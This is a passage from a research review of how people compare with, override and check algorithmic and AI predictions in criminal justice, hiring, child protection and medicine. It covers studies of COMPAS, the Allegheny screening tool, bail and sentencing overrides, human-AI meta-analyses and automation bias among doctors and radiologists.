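According to Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism*, individual people predicted recidivism correctly 63% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, and pooling their answers raised their accuracy to 67%. An average of 20 people judged each defendant, so the pooled figure is the accuracy of a kind of panel that defendants do not get in court.

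IEEE Spectrum's *Court software no better than Mechanical Turk at predicting repeat crime* reported that the company behind COMPAS called the study "highly misleading". The study reflected poorly on COMPAS but did little to discredit statistical formulas, because Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only two facts, age and number of previous convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 137.

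The lay people were no fairer than the software either. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts that in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a wrongly high score from COMPAS. Dressel and Farid's participants made similarly unequal errors, although nobody had told them the defendants' race. They could see previous offences, which averaged 4.95 for Black defendants and 2.59 for white defendants. Leaving race out of a file therefore does not prevent unequal errors, whether a person or a program makes the prediction.

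Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that Dressel and Farid's experiment had made the task too easy for people. Participants learned immediately after each answer whether they were right, whereas judges rarely find out, and never that quickly. Also, 48% of defendants in the Florida data were rearrested, so a person who expected about half of them to reoffend was already close to the actual rate. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people, with and without feedback, on four datasets.

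The table gives the share of correct predictions for two of them. The last column, calculated from the rearrest rates, shows the result of always predicting that the defendant will not be rearrested.

| | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Lin and colleagues' own formula | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest (48% of defendants) | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
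| Violent rearrest (11% of defendants) | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The first row reproduces the original result. In the second, people did much worse than COMPAS, mainly because they overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare violent rearrest was. But COMPAS did no better than a rule that ignores the defendant. When an outcome is rare, accuracy is a poor measure of how well software distinguishes higher-risk from lower-risk people.

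Lin and colleagues therefore also measured ranking, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended was rated at least as high a risk as a randomly chosen person who did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Published studies of American pretrial tools report AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, which is useful but far from reliable.

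People ranked defendants by risk of reoffending about as well as formulas did when they had only a few strongly predictive facts. With ten more facts, on subjects such as work and drinking, the formula improved and people mostly did not. In one dataset, the half of defendants whom people considered riskiest included 58% of those who went on to reoffend, compared with 50% for a random half. The figure was 74% for an established risk tool and 80% for Lin and colleagues' formula.

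This is the same pattern as in Meehl's field, and it counts against the idea that more information makes a human reviewer more accurate. The comparison differs from a courtroom, however, because the participants were lay people recruited online and all the extra facts were relevant and consistent, unlike those in a real case file. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) also reanalysed Dressel and Farid's data and disputed that lay people match statistical models.

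### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

All these studies count rearrests or missed court dates because courts record them. Courts do not record crimes that nobody reports or solves, and arrests depend partly on where the police look. Farid told IEEE Spectrum that the arrest rate for drug offences is nearly four times as high among Black people as among white people. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would reproduce any bias in policing and still get a perfect score in these comparisons.

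*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score.

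At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Selecting patients so that the two groups were equally sick at that threshold would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also retrained the software to predict illness instead of cost, which nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group.

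If someone had tested this software against a panel of doctors at predicting cost, the software would probably have been more accurate, and hospitals might have concluded that doctors should not interfere with it. A doctor seeing one patient at a time would also have had trouble noticing the bias, but would at least have been assessing illness rather than cost.

### Language models against professionals

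Since 2024, researchers have run similar comparisons with general-purpose language models, which can read a case file as a professional would. Most of these comparisons have not judged decisions by their real consequences.

The largest gaps between human and machine judgement have appeared in diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the diagnostician asks questions and orders tests. A Microsoft system built on OpenAI's o3 model reached the published diagnosis in 80% of cases, compared with 20% for practising doctors. The doctors could not search the internet or consult anyone, and the journal selects its cases because they are unusual. *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician* (Brodeur et al.) used ordinary records from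 a Boston emergency department. With only the information available when patients arrived, OpenAI's o1 got the diagnosis right or very nearly right in about two-thirds of cases, compared with roughly half for two experienced doctors. Senior doctors graded the answers without knowing which came from the machine. Neither study could show whether patients would have recovered faster with the model's diagnosis. Both models are now well behind the best ones available.

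In adjudication, there is usually no later event that could prove a judge right. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a hypothetical dispute that 61 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The model chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges chose it about half the time. This is a large improvement if the judges were making errors of law, but if some of them were bending the rule to avoid an unjust result, the score treats as an error something that people may want judges to do.

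*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, describes an experiment in which an American car lender randomly assigned loan applications to an ordinary scoring algorithm or to human underwriters. The algorithm's loans earned about 10% more profit and had about 7% fewer defaults. The design avoids some of the selective labels problem, because a refused loan earns the lender nothing whether software or a person refused it. It does not show how many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

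In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with either an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. Recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups, so the experiment shows that the software gathered better information than the recruiters did, but does not show that it would choose better employees. The result reverses the old finding that people are good at gathering facts and worse at combining them.

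Even when software is clearly more accurate than people, accuracy scores alone don't show how much a human reviewer could add. Suppose that a model diagnoses 67 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor 55, roughly as in Boston. The doctor might be right about none of the 33 patients the model gets wrong, or about all of them. A reviewer could add nothing in the first case, but in the second, a reviewer who always chose correctly between the two answers would get every diagnosis right. Estimating how much a reviewer would add requires data on where the doctor's and the model's diagnoses differ, and on what the doctor does after seeing the model's answer.

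## What happens when officials and managers override deployed systems

Employers, courts and child protection offices often record both a system's recommendation and the decision a person then made. Researchers can follow up the people affected to estimate whether overrides, meaning decisions that depart from the recommendation, improved or worsened outcomes. Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

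### Exceptions to a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on which answers had predicted success among earlier workers. Recruiters saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

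The researchers judged a hire mainly by how long the worker stayed. The companies paid for weeks of training, and half of the workers who left did so within about 99 days. The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare sites that had it with sites that did not yet. New workers stayed about 25% longer where recruiters had the test.

Recruiters with the test therefore did better than recruiters without it. To see whether following the test more closely would have improved their results further, the researchers counted exceptions, which were cases where a recruiter hired a yellow applicant over a green one in the same pool, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. On average, recruiters made 22% of the exceptions possible in their pools.

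Recruiters whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time than those hired by colleagues at the same site from similar applicants. The benefit of the test was also smaller at sites with more exceptions. It was about 26% at a site with an average exception rate and about 9% at a site one standard deviation above that.

Companies do not normally learn how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, but some applicants whom recruiters passed over were hired in a later month. Green applicants who had been passed over for reds stayed 14% longer than those reds, and yellow applicants stayed 12% longer. Greens who had been passed over for yellows stayed only 4% longer than those yellows, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence against hiring a red applicant as an exception is therefore much stronger than the evidence against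 hiring a yellow one.

In data from the six companies that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that recruiters had knowingly chosen people who would leave sooner but work faster.

The data do not include job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined looks the same as one who ignored the test. The pattern held in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where recruiters were less likely to run out of green applicants. But every recruiter had some discretion, so the study cannot show how the test would have performed alone. The recruiters also did not usually supervise the people they hired, and the jobs involved no teamwork. A manager choosing a colleague for a more complex job might know more about the applicants that a questionnaire would miss.

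### Bail decisions in an American city

Mistaken overrides are easier to identify in bail decisions, because the law often gives bail judges a single aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The law there required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime. An algorithm scored both risks from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

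A judge may override the algorithm only because she is more lenient than the people who set its threshold. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again, and compared that with the number among the 80 the judge released.

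Some of the algorithm's 80 would be people whom the judge had jailed, so the data don't show how they would have behaved if released. To estimate this, the researchers relied on the near-random assignment of judges to cases, as in the New York study. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 85% see 12% of those released misbehave, and judges who release 95% see 13% misbehave. Extending that line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 13.5% for the whole group, including the people whom most judges jailed.

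Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new violent crimes, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

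The judges chose so poorly that the misconduct rate among the people they released (15.9%) was higher than it would have been if the city had released everyone (14.7%). Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct, because the judges released only 83% of defendants. For every 100 defendants, about 15 would have misbehaved instead of about 13, and 17 more would have waited for trial at home.

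The 90% figure depends on the extended lines. Without them, and without using the random assignment of judges, the data would fit anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. When the researchers extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst case for the algorithm about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The comparison with random release is much less certain, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

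These judges also had little chance to learn anything new about a defendant. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked no questions. The German bank advisor, by contrast, learned about the severance payment by dealing with the customer. The Wisconsin judge described in the previous section, who made better bail decisions than a formula, was also only one judge and may have been unusually good.

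Letting only the good judges override would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to tell reliably who was good, even with about 600 cases per judge. The differences between judges were not just luck, since a judge's results in the first half of the period predicted the second half fairly well. A welfare office whose reviewers each decide a few dozen appeals a year would find it even harder to identify its good reviewers.

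### Sentencing in Virginia

In 2002 Virginia began to score people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences on their risk of another serious conviction. The state recommended an alternative to jail or prison for roughly the 25% with the lowest scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed this recommendation for fewer than half of them.

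The score still influenced judges. Defendants just on either side of the cutoff are nearly alike, but only those below it get the lenient recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The researchers also compared eligible defendants with defendants whom the policy did not cover, before and after it began. Judges had shifted punishment from low scorers to high scorers, leaving total incarceration unchanged, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

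Judges' treatment of young defendants explains part of this. Age is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young people got high scores, but judges often sentenced them leniently. After Virginia introduced the score, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences lengthened by 12%, both relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

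Whether these overrides were mistakes depends on what sentencing is for. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Solove and Matsumi say a prediction cannot replace this kind of judgement. Because judges may be lenient for this reason, a study that counts only crimes will overstate how often they make mistakes. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, incarceration would have fallen but young people's sentences would have been longer.

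The score was also a weak predictor, so judges who ignored it gave up little information. In an online appendix, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report an AUC of 0.58, where guessing would give 0.5. A machine-learning model they built with more data reached only 0.59. The people scored had all been convicted of nonviolent offences and were fairly similar to each other, which made them hard to rank.

### Screening reports of child abuse

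Since 2016, staff who screen reports of possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. The score is based on administrative records and estimates the chance of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The screener decides whether the county investigates, but the default for the highest scores is to investigate.

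For a time, a software fault caused this system to miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw wrong scores for some children. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners saw. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override the highest scores.

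This kind of evidence was missing for the police in Durham. The Allegheny screeners did not accept scores automatically. They had also heard the caller's report, which could make a badly wrong score look odd. But the errors came from faulty inputs, which people may notice more easily than a poor prediction from correct data.

Screeners also narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues' summary of their own research, covers August 2016 to May 2018. If the county had let the tool decide alone, it would have investigated 68% of the Black children and 50% of the white children reported to it. The screeners, who saw the scores, investigated 50% and 43%, a gap of 7 percentage points instead of 18.

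These investigation rates cannot show whether the screeners dropped needless investigations or missed children in danger. Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of far more children of both races, and a higher threshold might have changed the size of the tool's racial gap.

### Trials in child protection

Grimon and Mills, in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with 4,681 cases at an American child welfare agency. Workers deciding which families to investigate saw an algorithm's score in only some cases. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 29% lower when workers saw the score, and disadvantaged groups benefited most. Hospital admissions are a better measure than removals from home because the agency's decisions do not directly determine them.

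The workers achieved this without following the score. An earlier version of the research reported that workers with the tool became less likely to investigate families with high predicted risk and more likely to investigate those with low predicted risk. The researchers found that the tool led workers to look harder at other information about the case, and that they then picked out children in greater danger at every level of predicted risk. Measuring only how often workers agreed with the score would have made the tool look like a failure.

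*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* covers a trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, of 4,752 child welfare referrals over 14 months, in which supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual records. With the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to receive services or enter foster care, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

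Both trials compared people who had a score with people who did not. Like the study by Amit Haim that Lobel cites, they show that software can help workers, but not that workers improve on the software. Grimon and Mills tested the second claim by simulation and found that workers and the algorithm together did better on both harm and equity than the algorithm would have done alone. Critics of human review say this result is hard to achieve. The finding depends on modelling what the algorithm would have done, because software did not decide any family's case in the trial.

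### Information, feedback and incentives

The bail judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and treated the facts it used in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues concluded that the two groups differed in how they used facts the algorithm did not have.

The judges who did worse were less likely than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whose files listed aggravating factors that did predict misconduct, such as a threat to a victim. In a survey of 28 of the judges, those who did worse gave more weight to race, and those who did better gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources. European guidelines tell a reviewer to consider all the relevant data. The weaker judges also considered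 more than the algorithm's data, but they relied on the wrong information.

To check whether the judges' extra information helped, the researchers modeled the habits of the better and weaker judges using only the algorithm's data. The better judges outperformed the model of themselves, so the extra information was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than their model, and would have made fewer mistakes by applying their usual rules to the algorithm's data alone.

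The better judges' advantage may have come partly from the conditions they set for the people they released. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely than the weaker judges to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while the weaker judges relied more on cash bail. If treatment prevented some crimes, the better judges' defendants would have had lower misconduct rates even if those judges were no better at predicting who was dangerous. A human can sometimes improve a decision by choosing an option the software does not offer, such as drug treatment, which the bail algorithm could not recommend.

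The researchers found no clear link between the quality of a judge's overrides and the judge's years on the bench, political party or whether they had a law degree. Former police officers were less likely to be among the judges who made better overrides.

One reason may be that the judges got little useful feedback. Bail judges did not usually handle the later cases of people they had released, and nobody can tell a judge whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Recruiters at the hiring companies also did not usually manage the people they hired. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, feedback greatly improved lay people's predictions of violent rearrest.

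The outcomes judges do hear about can mislead them. Some judges had handled the case of a defendant who was then arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape, while awaiting trial at home. Over their next four shifts, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants, while the better judges' release rate barely changed. Across all the judges, the extra detentions fell mainly on people with low scores, and misconduct did not measurably drop.

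Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular reports on what happened to the people they released, though they did not test this. The reports would show which released defendants reoffended but not which jailed defendants would have been harmless if released, so they might make judges harsher.

Judges also have an incentive to choose jail. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has larger consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A recommendation for release can offset this incentive by giving the judge a justification to cite if the person reoffends. Virginia's score for people convicted of sex offences could only justify longer sentences, but average sentences fell after judges began to see it. Stevenson and Doleac tentatively suggest that low scores gave judges political cover for leniency.

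Better evidence of this effect comes from Kentucky, where the state began in June 2011 to recommend that judges not set money bail for lower-risk defendants. Albright compared cases on either side of the risk cutoff before and after the change, and found that the recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases. She argues that judges would be blamed less for a mistake if they had followed a recommendation.

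Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance in Kentucky would have raised the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only 4.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual behavior soon after the vote. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether officials are improving decisions, because they may follow a system to protect themselves from public pressure or add mistakes when they override it.

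### Do scores reduce racial bias?

Lobel argues that risk scores in criminal justice reduce racial bias. The New York bail simulation supports this claim for a model that makes every decision. In practice judges keep the final say, so two comparisons matter: the score alone against people who can override it, and people who have the score against people who do not.

| Setting | Score alone, compared with people overriding it | People with the score, compared with people without it |
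|---|---|---|
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Racial gap no larger than that of about two-thirds of judges | Not measured |
| Sentencing, Virginia | Gap perhaps slightly larger, in a simulation | No change statewide; larger gap in the courts that used the score most |
| Child protection, Allegheny County | Gap of 18 points, against 7 for screeners | Gap narrowed |
| Child protection, trial by Grimon and Mills | Less equitable, in a simulation | Fewer investigations of Black children, and less harm to disadvantaged groups |
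| Child protection, Northampton County | Not measured | No sign of a wider gap |

The bail results support Lobel's argument most strongly. Among defendants who posed the same risk, Angelova and colleagues found that only about a third of judges had a smaller gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants than the algorithm did. Judges whose overrides were more accurate also tended to have smaller gaps. After the violent arrests described above, the release rate for non-white defendants fell by 10 percentage points, while the rate for white defendants barely changed. For most of these judges, following the algorithm would probably have reduced both error and bias.

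In Virginia, judges' discretion widened the racial gap in sentences among defendants with the same risk score. Stevenson and Doleac found that Black defendants received sentences about 12% to 15% longer than other defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. In the courts where the score had the most influence, the racial gap grew, both because Black defendants had higher scores on average and because judges were more willing to excuse a high score when the defendant was white. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no change in the gap, though their estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences.

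In a 2019 paper on Kentucky's bail reform, Albright found that judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. A rule that treats people with the same score alike can therefore produce unequal results when officials decide who gets an exception.

Lobel's claim is too broad to describe how courts use scores. Bail software that judges could not override might narrow racial gaps in some places, but the gaps in Virginia judges' decisions did not narrow when they got a score. Child protection provides better evidence that scores can reduce bias. In Allegheny County, the gaps between Black and white children in investigations and in removals from home both narrowed after screeners began using a score, partly because they were free to depart from it. An analysis of wrongly investigated and wrongly dismissed reports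 suggests that children of both races were better off.

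## Experiments on people who check machine advice

In an experiment, unlike in a courtroom, researchers can use cases whose right answers they already know. They can also decide who sees the software's advice and make some of it wrong on purpose.

The most useful experiments measure how well people judge a set of cases alone, how well the software judges the same cases alone, and how well people judge them with the software's answers. Many researchers do not test the software alone, so their experiments, like the child protection trials, cannot show whether people improve on the software's judgments.

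*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks that researchers ran with the same interface and equally accurate AI. The figures are the share of correct answers.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the AI alone was another 4 points better. With the birds, people and AI together did better than either alone. On accuracy alone, a combination is worth having only if it beats both the people and the AI working separately. An office that already uses software might want to compare the combination only with the software. That comparison can lead to a different answer only where people are more accurate than the software, and in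 that case the office should probably ask why it uses the software at all.

### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons, which the researchers put on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.5 a medium one.

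People working with AI performed better than people alone, by 0.64 on average. But they performed 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better partner alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing between fixed options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (such as writing or making images) | +0.19 |
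| AI more accurate than people | −0.54 |
| People more accurate than AI | +0.46 |

Loans, benefits and bail are decision tasks. The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between decision and creation tasks is probably not due to chance.

When the AI was more accurate than people, people who made the final decision with its help did about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone. This supports critics of human review, who have that situation in mind. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as is usual in human review. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling which of the AI's answers to trust, but they did not test this.

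Results varied widely around the averages, and the researchers could explain only some of the variation. Most experiments counted every mistake equally, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that people might still be worth including if they prevent rare but terrible errors. The baseline is also a little too high, because the better partner was chosen after the results were in and may have been lucky. This could explain part of a small gap like 0.23, but hardly a gap of 0.54.

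The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.35). They did better together when they divided the work. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most researchers still do not collect the evidence needed to decide whether a person should be involved. The agents may have misread some papers, and the team checked only 30 at each stage.

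Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 conclusion is too pessimistic. They reviewed all 74 papers behind it and found that a typical participant had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never learned which answers were right. That gives people little chance to learn when the AI makes mistakes. In the few studies that did tell people the right answers, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.12. In the other studies, they did worse by 0.17. Both figures could be due to chance, and no experiment had randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not.

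The criticism is fair, but it gives only limited support to human review in practice. Officials such as bail judges get little useful feedback, so the experiments without feedback may describe their situation quite well.

### Lay people with risk scores

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen reported an experiment in which 554 people recruited online predicted whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Those who saw a risk score made better predictions than those who did not, but worse predictions than the score alone. They were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the score's.

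*Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) lists three principles that Green and Chen proposed for people who work with an algorithm. The algorithm should make their predictions more accurate. They should be able to judge their own accuracy and the algorithm's, and rely on it accordingly. They should use it without bias by race, sex or other sensitive attributes. In a further experiment on pretrial release and loans, the researchers varied how and when people saw the algorithm's score. Only the accuracy principle was met consistently. No matter how the score was presented, people did not rely on it more when it was right than when it was wrong.

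The racial pattern in the 2019 experiment matters for the argument that a human can soften a biased score. A high score raised people's estimates more when the defendant was Black, and people who departed from the score were more likely to go above it for Black defendants than for white ones. Researchers found a similar pattern among judges in Kentucky and Virginia, who were more willing to make lenient exceptions for white defendants.

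*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) treats Green and Chen's work as proof that the human in the loop cannot reliably correct the AI's errors. The experiments don't support a claim that strong, because their participants were lay people predicting something hard to predict, and the people classifying birds evidently did know when to disagree with the AI.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

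A reviewer might accept software's advice about some groups more readily than about others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this *selective adherence* and tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands.

Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second, the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether they thought the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

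Selective adherence could create a gap between groups even if the software produced none, much as unequal rates of appeal can. But the participants in these two experiments were not officials. For the third, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no selective adherence. The researchers think a recent Dutch scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on families receiving childcare benefits had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They may be right, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and the public. The three experiments therefore provide good evidence that lay people can follow advice selectively, but no direct evidence that officials do.

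### Automation bias among doctors

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied how pilots and volunteers in simulated flights used automated aids. Volunteers with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed problems that volunteers without an aid noticed. *Black Box Warning*, an article about AI in medicine, recounts the researchers' explanation that people given automated cues try less hard to find other information.

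Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as stopping a family's benefit because the system wrongly flagged it. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, such as never looking at a fraudulent claim because the system did not flag it. Heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*.

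Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* covers, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were wrong. The last column applies the condition that a reviewer must correct more errors than they add.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Review would help only if the AI were wrong in more than |
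|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 51% of cases |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 43% of cases |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 28% of cases |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists would have made results worse unless the AI was quite bad. They gave a wrong rating for more than half of the AI's wrong suggestions, either accepting the suggestion or replacing it with another wrong answer, and for almost one in five of its correct suggestions.

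Language models may be harder to check because they give fluent reasons for wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the sound recommendations did no harm, the loss on the three cases with flawed ones averaged about 28 points.

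Every doctor in that trial had access to the AI, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. A simulation with 223 health professionals did include that comparison. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without advice, while correct advice made a right answer much more likely.

The comparison with unaided doctors matters because software often fails on hard cases that people would also get wrong. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), doctors using AI did much worse on the cases it got wrong, but doctors without AI did about equally badly on those cases, so the drop does not by itself show automation bias.

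### Doctors who gain little from a better model

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

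The doctors may never have seen answers as good as those GPT-4 gave when it worked alone. In that test, GPT-4 answered a prompt that the researchers had written and refined. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and many had rarely or never used a language model. Some of the gap therefore reflects how they used the tool rather than how they judged its answers.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors an AI system built to work on cases with them. The AI and the doctor each assessed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 85% when the AI's assessment came first and 82% when their own came first, compared with 75% for doctors with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not reliably different from either score for doctors working with the AI.

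In a third trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), Goh's team tested 92 doctors on treatment decisions rather than diagnosis. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes to each case. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the doctors with GPT-4 again did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

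Doctors did not reliably improve on the model in any of these trials. Much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4, and they probably make fewer mistakes for doctors to correct.

### Why radiologists misuse a good prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tried to find out what goes wrong in people's reasoning. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities in chest X-rays. Each radiologist read some X-rays with an AI's predicted probability, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The researchers treated the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the right answer.

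The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's on average, but did not make them more accurate overall. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate. Someone who combined both kinds of information perfectly would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

Agarwal and colleagues' data fit a model in which radiologists make two mistakes. They give the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treat it as independent of what they have already seen, even though both come from the same X-ray.

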